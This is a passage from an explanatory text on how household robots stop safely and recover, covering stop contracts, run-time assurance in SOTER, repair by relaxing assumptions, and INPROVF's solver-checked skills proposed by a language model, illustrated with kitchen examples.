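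*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds a second policy that controls the fall when the robot can no longer stop upright. A kitchen robot's stop needs a similar fallback for when its main assumption fails.

Sun and colleagues' humanoid comes to rest standing with both arms raised, which is no use to a robot holding soup. A household stop also has to deal with whatever the robot has started. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, argue that safety obligations continue after a task ends, until the surroundings are safe. A robot that abandons a request while carrying a filled container must still steady it or put it down. For the kitchen, the contract could be:

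| Part | Clause |
|---|---|
| Assumption, at the start | The pan tilts by less than ten degrees, and a clear heatproof surface is within reach |
| Assumption, throughout | The arm has power, and the perception module keeps its contract |
| Guarantee | Within 15 seconds the pan stands on that surface with its handle inside the edge, and the gripper is empty |
| Guarantee, if there is no such surface or perception fails | The arm holds the pan still and level, and an alarm sounds |
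| Unfinished duties | Each duty keeps its original deadline until the robot fulfils it, or a person or the power timer takes it over |

SafeGate's permanent halt would be much safer if it blocked every action except those this contract requires.

The robot also needs evidence before it clears a duty. Tsai and colleagues count a new observation of the same object, a valid confirmation or a trusted physical model as evidence. If the halt interrupts "switch hob, off", the duty should stay open until, for example, the power meter reads zero.

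Tests of whether a robot stops safely have to continue after it stops moving. *SafeStage* (2026), a set of simulated manipulation tests, keeps the simulation running for five seconds after a task succeeds while the robot holds its pose. That is long enough to detect a pan falling off the worktop, but not a stove ring that becomes dangerous after ten minutes.

### Switching to a trusted controller

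Run-time assurance allows a robot to recover without abandoning its task. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, pair each untrusted controller, such as a learned policy, with a slower one that engineers have verified. A decision module checks the robot's state at intervals of length Δ. While the untrusted controller is in charge, the switching condition is:

> switch if any possible commands could take the robot out of the safe states within 2Δ

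The module looks two intervals ahead because it won't check again for one interval, and the trusted controller may need another to issue its first command. Suppose the arm moves at no more than 0.5 m/s, the module checks every 0.1 seconds, and the arm is holding a bowl 12 cm from a cupboard. The bowl can travel at most 10 cm in two intervals, so the learned skill keeps control. If the bowl is only 7 cm away at the next check, the module switches to the trusted controller. The bowl can travel another 5 cm before that controller acts, which leaves at least 2 cm for braking.

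The proof also places conditions on the trusted controller and on the return of control:

- From every safe state, the trusted controller keeps the robot in safe states indefinitely.
- The module returns control only in a smaller region, from which no possible command can cause a violation within 2Δ.

Under the first condition, a state can be unsafe before any collision happens. If the arm needs 3 cm to brake from full speed, a bowl moving toward the cupboard at that speed from 2 cm away is already in an unsafe state. The switch in the example would then come too late, and the designer would have to enlarge the margin.

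The proof's only assumption about the untrusted controller is which commands it can issue. A learned skill could therefore violate every clause of its own contract without breaking the safety rule.

Desai and colleagues tested this on a drone. A flight between four points took 10 seconds with the untrusted controller, 24 seconds with the trusted one, and 14 seconds with switching between them. The untrusted controller sometimes collided with obstacles when used alone. In 104 hours of simulated flight, trusted controllers took over and averted a potential failure 109 times, yet untrusted ones flew the drone more than 96 percent of the time. There were also 34 crashes. In each, the module had switched, but the computer did not run the trusted controller in time. The proof assumes that it does, so the fallback also needed a way to ensure this.

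The drone had an easier task than a kitchen robot. Its obstacles were fixed and known, there was no wind, and the software could trust the position estimates. Its fallback was also easy to specify, since a drone can fly cautiously or land. In a kitchen, the right fallback depends on what the gripper holds. The robot should put down a pan, keep hold of a knife and let go of a child's sleeve. To verify any of these actions, engineers would need to model contact, liquids and people, and they would also need positions from learned perception.

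The switching condition causes another problem, because the possible commands include opening the gripper. A released pan falls about 20 cm in 0.2 seconds, and no controller can catch it, so the module would never let a learned skill carry a pan. A designer would first have to rule out the command to open the gripper, for example with ordinary code that locks the gripper while the wrist sensor registers a load.

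The hob suits this method better. SOTER's battery safeguard lands the drone when the charge left after two more intervals might be too low to land. A kitchen robot could treat time the same way. If putting down a load and turning the knob takes at most 45 seconds, the module must interrupt the task shortly before 555 of the permitted 600 seconds have passed. But a learned "switch hob, off" component would be a poor choice for the trusted controller, and a timer that cuts the power is easier to verify.

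### Replanning with the skills that remain

*Physical AI* distinguishes between removing the immediate hazard, restoring conditions in which the robot can achieve its goal, and resuming the task. Stopping the robot only removes the immediate hazard. For the other two, the planner has to identify which contracts it can still rely on, which depends on what failed.

- If a child moved the bowl, the assumption of "pour" failed. The planner can call the skill again once the bowl is back in place.
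- If "place pan" tilted the pan while its assumption held, the evidence for its contract is now in doubt. A cautious planner leaves the skill out until engineers have retested it.
- If perception broke its contract, the planner can't confirm any precondition that depends on the object list. Very few skills remain, and stopping may be the only option.

The robot should use its remaining skills to fulfil the open duties before it returns to the soup. But losing one skill can disable others. Suppose "place pan" becomes unavailable just after the pouring, and the robot has no separate stopping routine. The planner can't call "switch hob" either, because the pan is still in the gripper. The robot then has to ask a person to take over or find a skill it doesn't yet have.

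### Relaxing an assumption and finding new skills

Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024) automate the search for such a skill in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*. They write their specifications in GR(1), the fragment of temporal logic that the extended version of Pacti uses. In their demonstration, a Hello Robot Stretch (a wheeled robot with one arm) has to take a cup to an assembly table when the cup is full and return it to a loading table when it is empty. The specification assumes that a full cup becomes empty only on the assembly table, and forbids the robot from bringing an empty cup into the assembly area.

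1. The software builds a strategy that achieves the task under the assumptions, and a monitor that checks them.
2. The cup becomes empty while the robot is halfway to the assembly table. The monitor compares the state before, the active skill and the state after, and finds a transition that the assumptions rule out. The software interrupts the skill.
3. The software relaxes the assumption from "always ψ" to "always (ψ or this transition)". For an assumption about the surroundings, this admits only the observed change, in the same state and during the same skill.
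4. It makes the current state the new starting point and puts the interrupted goal first.
5. It checks whether any strategy can still achieve the task. Here none can, because the robot may not continue and has no skill that starts halfway.
6. It searches for new skills by randomly changing the preconditions and effects of existing ones. A motion planner tries to turn each suggestion into a real movement. If it can't, the software rules out that suggestion and continues.
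7. In the demonstration, the search produced two movements that took the cup back to the loading area. The software built a new strategy with them, and the robot resumed work.

The demonstration included two other violations, in which someone moved an obstacle that the specification assumed would stay still.

| Violation | Relaxing the assumption | Finding new skills | Building the new strategy |
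|---|---|---|---|
| A stone occupies the place meant for a block | 0.4 s | 16 s | 1.1 s |
| The cup becomes empty on the way | 0.4 s | 10.7 s | 1.4 s |
| A cone blocks the route | 0.5 s | 95 s | 2.6 s |

All three recoveries worked, but they came from a single run, so they don't establish a success rate. The robot also had unusually good information, because a motion-capture system located the objects and a person typed in whether the cup was empty.

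Meng and Kress-Gazit name two kinds of violation that their method can't repair. If the robot's motions are unreliable, a new plan doesn't help. And if the current state already breaks a hard safety rule, no new skill can make the specification achievable. For example, a handle that sticks out already breaks the rule about hot rings and handles, so the method can't repair the violation, even though one push would fix it. A designer who wants the robot to fix this needs to add a recovery contract with a deadline for moving the handle inside.

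### Letting a language model propose the skills

The random search becomes too slow as the number of predicates grows. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, to propose the skills. The model first describes the predicates and the robot's current strategy in plain language. It then receives these descriptions along with the existing skills, the task and the violation, and returns new skills in a fixed format.

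The software checks each proposal in two stages. A parser first rejects skills with the wrong form, such as a skill whose precondition includes something the robot can't control. A solver then adds the remaining skills to the relaxed specification and checks whether some strategy achieves the task whatever the surroundings do within the limits of that specification. If none does, the solver constructs a counterstrategy, a way for the surroundings to prevent the robot from achieving the task. The software uses the counterstrategy to produce a short message telling the language model which skill breaks which safety rule or which goal remains out of reach. The model has up to five rounds.

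Meng and colleagues tested 12 violations in four simulated workspaces, with three trials of each.

| Version | Successful repairs |
|---|---|
| INPROVF | 97.22% (35 of 36) |
| Without feedback from the solver | 72.22% (26 of 36) |
| Without plain-language descriptions | 55.56% (20 of 36) |

In the small factory example, INPROVF took 92.36 seconds on average and the random search took 144.05 seconds. In the three larger examples, the random search never finished within the 3,000-second limit. When the researchers let it run past the limit on one of these violations, the computer ran out of memory after more than five hours. INPROVF's times exclude preparing the plain-language descriptions, which the software does once per workspace. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may also be unfair because the search ran as unoptimised code on an ordinary processor, while the language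 model ran on highly optimised graphics hardware.

The solver makes it safe to use proposals from an unreliable model, but only for what the specification describes. It shows that the new skills would achieve the task if they worked as written, so a proposal to "move the pan to the sink" could pass even if no policy can do it. Meng and Kress-Gazit's robot could produce new movements with a motion planner, but a new learned skill would need training and trials before anyone relied on its contract.

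Both methods can also be too slow for a kitchen robot. A robot that searched for 90 seconds would miss the 60-second deadline for turning off the hob. The robot should therefore carry out its stopping contract first, including any urgent duties, and then search for a repair.

### Which kitchen assumptions the robot may relax

Meng and Kress-Gazit's method relaxes every safety assumption that the monitor finds violated, with no way to mark one as protected. In the kitchen, the results would differ widely depending on which assumption was relaxed.

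| Assumption | What happened | Effect of relaxing it |
|---|---|---|
| The bowl stays where it is | Someone moved it along the worktop | Harmless, because the robot can fetch it from the new place |
| The front ring stays clear | Someone put a chopping board on the cold ring | Harmless, because the robot can use another ring |
| The front ring stays clear | Someone put a chopping board on the hot ring | Hazardous, because the robot may carry on elsewhere while the board burns |
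| Nobody touches the pan | A child pulled the handle of the hot pan | Hazardous, because the robot may treat this as normal and carry on |
| "Switch hob, off" turns the ring off | The skill ran but the ring stayed on | Acceptable if the duty to turn off the hob remains a guarantee |

The example of the two chopping boards shows why it helps to relax only the exact transition. If "ring on" is one of the predicates, the software can admit a board on a cold ring without also admitting one on a hot ring. Without that predicate, it can't distinguish the two cases.

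Relaxing an assumption leaves the robot's guarantees unchanged, so in contract terms the new specification refines the old one. But the software also rebuilds the monitor from the relaxed assumptions, so the new monitor won't report a child who pulls the handle again in the same circumstances. If no guarantee covers children near hot pans, the robot has lost its only protection against that hazard.

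Before allowing an assumption to be relaxed, a designer should therefore check that the guarantees cover every harm the assumption helps to prevent. "The bowl stays where it is" can be relaxed, since moving the bowl only delays the soup. Relaxing "Nobody touches the pan" is unsafe until the contract also specifies what the robot must do when a child comes near. Until then, the robot should respond to a violation by switching to the stopping contract and calling an adult.

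Perception errors are another reason to be cautious about relaxing assumptions. If a reflection makes the bowl appear to jump across the worktop, the software would add the jump to the things it assumes bowls can do. Later plans would have to allow for it, and after enough such errors the solver might find no strategy for warming soup. A designer could require a second observation before the software relaxes an assumption, and have each relaxation expire unless a person confirms it.
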